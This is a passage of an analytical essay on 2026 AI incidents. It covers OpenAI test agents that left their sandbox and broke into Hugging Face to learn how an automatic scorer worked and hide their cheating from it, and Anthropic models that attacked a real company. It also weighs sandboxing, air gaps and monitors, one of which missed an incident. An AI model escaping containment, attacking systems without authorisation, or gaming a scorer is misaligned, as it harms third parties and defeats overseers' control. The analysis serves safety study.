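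In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its error was fairly close to an honest mistake, although it hardly checked its assumption. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, was more willing to acknowledge possible harm when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, but its actions did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

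### The break-in at Hugging Face

Booth (2026) describes a more serious incident in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to early reports, the models were looking for material that would help them score higher. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, corrected this account, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They found that the agents could already produce the answers without solving the tasks properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could keep it from detecting this.

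The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version OpenAI was using did not check how an agent had reached an answer, so the break-in did not improve the scores. An honest mistake helped cause the attack. If the agents had known how the scorer worked, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could still have cheated in a less conspicuous way. OpenAI might then have mistaken their scores for genuine skill.

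Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but carried on, while others refused to take part. Those that carried on were not making an honest error, and their behavior fits Shah and colleagues' description of misalignment because they had recognized that their actions were probably unwanted. OpenAI calls reward hacking a primary driver and also blames the agents' persistence with tasks that looked impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

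The agents' aim came from the test, and they wrote about it openly in their reasoning, so the incident does not look like the result of a long-hidden plan either. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they tried hard to hide their cheating from the scorer. There had also been warning signs. OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand its significance.

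In this respect, the break-in is more like Babcock and colleagues' *Super Mario* example than Bostrom's treacherous turn. The system in the *Super Mario* example was also trying only to get a high score.

The evidence for this reading of the agents' motives is limited. The independent investigators looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, although unauthorized activity began in May and continued after July 13. They also had to rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning. This calls for caution because Anthropic, after its own incidents, regretted making strong claims about what its models believed based on what they had written.

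### Does the incident strengthen the case for isolation?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the isolation was too weak. She told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure, and that this one was not truly sealed because the models could still connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, whose operators often use an air gap, physically cutting a system off from the internet. She said nuclear plants and large technology companies have very different standards of safety.

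On this view, the incident shows that isolation matters more than AI companies had thought and that they should do it properly. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes, further restricted internet access, and paused part of the training of its latest models while it strengthened its security. Anthropic likewise believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, though it considers isolation only one of several necessary defences.

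Others doubt that stronger containment will be enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what people should expect of much more powerful models if developers can't contain this one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, supports stronger containment but thinks the world should prepare for even the best practices to fall short. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from sandboxes before, and that it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI could do.

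These views are compatible to some extent. The OpenAI employee's experience is strong evidence against relying on sandboxes that keep some connections open, but much weaker evidence against air gaps. An air gap would also reduce usefulness less than it first appears, at least for some tests. A developer could copy the approved software into the sealed environment beforehand, just as a stored collection of documents can replace part of the live web.

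Hobbhahn's worry is harder to answer because it concerns future systems. The break-in is a reason to raise both estimates in the earlier model of isolation's value, the chance of harm with isolation and the chance without it. Isolation becomes more valuable only if the chance without it rises more. Khlaaf's proposal would lower the chance of harm from an isolated system, but it would not stop people from acting on a dangerous answer.

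Besides strengthening the sandbox, developers could also improve monitoring. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of models' reasoning during the test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is easier to catch an incident that investigators have already studied than a new one. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. A sandbox avoids this type of failure because its restrictions don't depend on judging whether a network is real.

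Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a different lesson in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), arguing that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI. His company's business depends on sharing models openly, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Capable models could help defenders find weaknesses, but wider access would also give similar abilities to more people, including some who don't isolate their systems at all.

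How often such failures happen is still unclear. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards. It later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions can make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure during such tests, so rates from the incident can't be applied to ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond its four. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and not all of these gave a model an opportunity or reason to attack anyone.

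Neither case measures the effect of accuracy on its own. Mythos Preview differed from Opus 4.6 in its abilities, its training and the access people gave it, so Anthropic's comparison can't separate the effect of fewer mistakes from the effects of those differences. Anthropic was also judging its own product and gave no probabilities, although it had little commercial reason to call its newest model its riskiest. The break-in is firmer evidence, but it proves only that existing models can get out of a real developer's sandbox without any long-hidden aim. It can't show whether an air gap would have held, because OpenAI did not use one.
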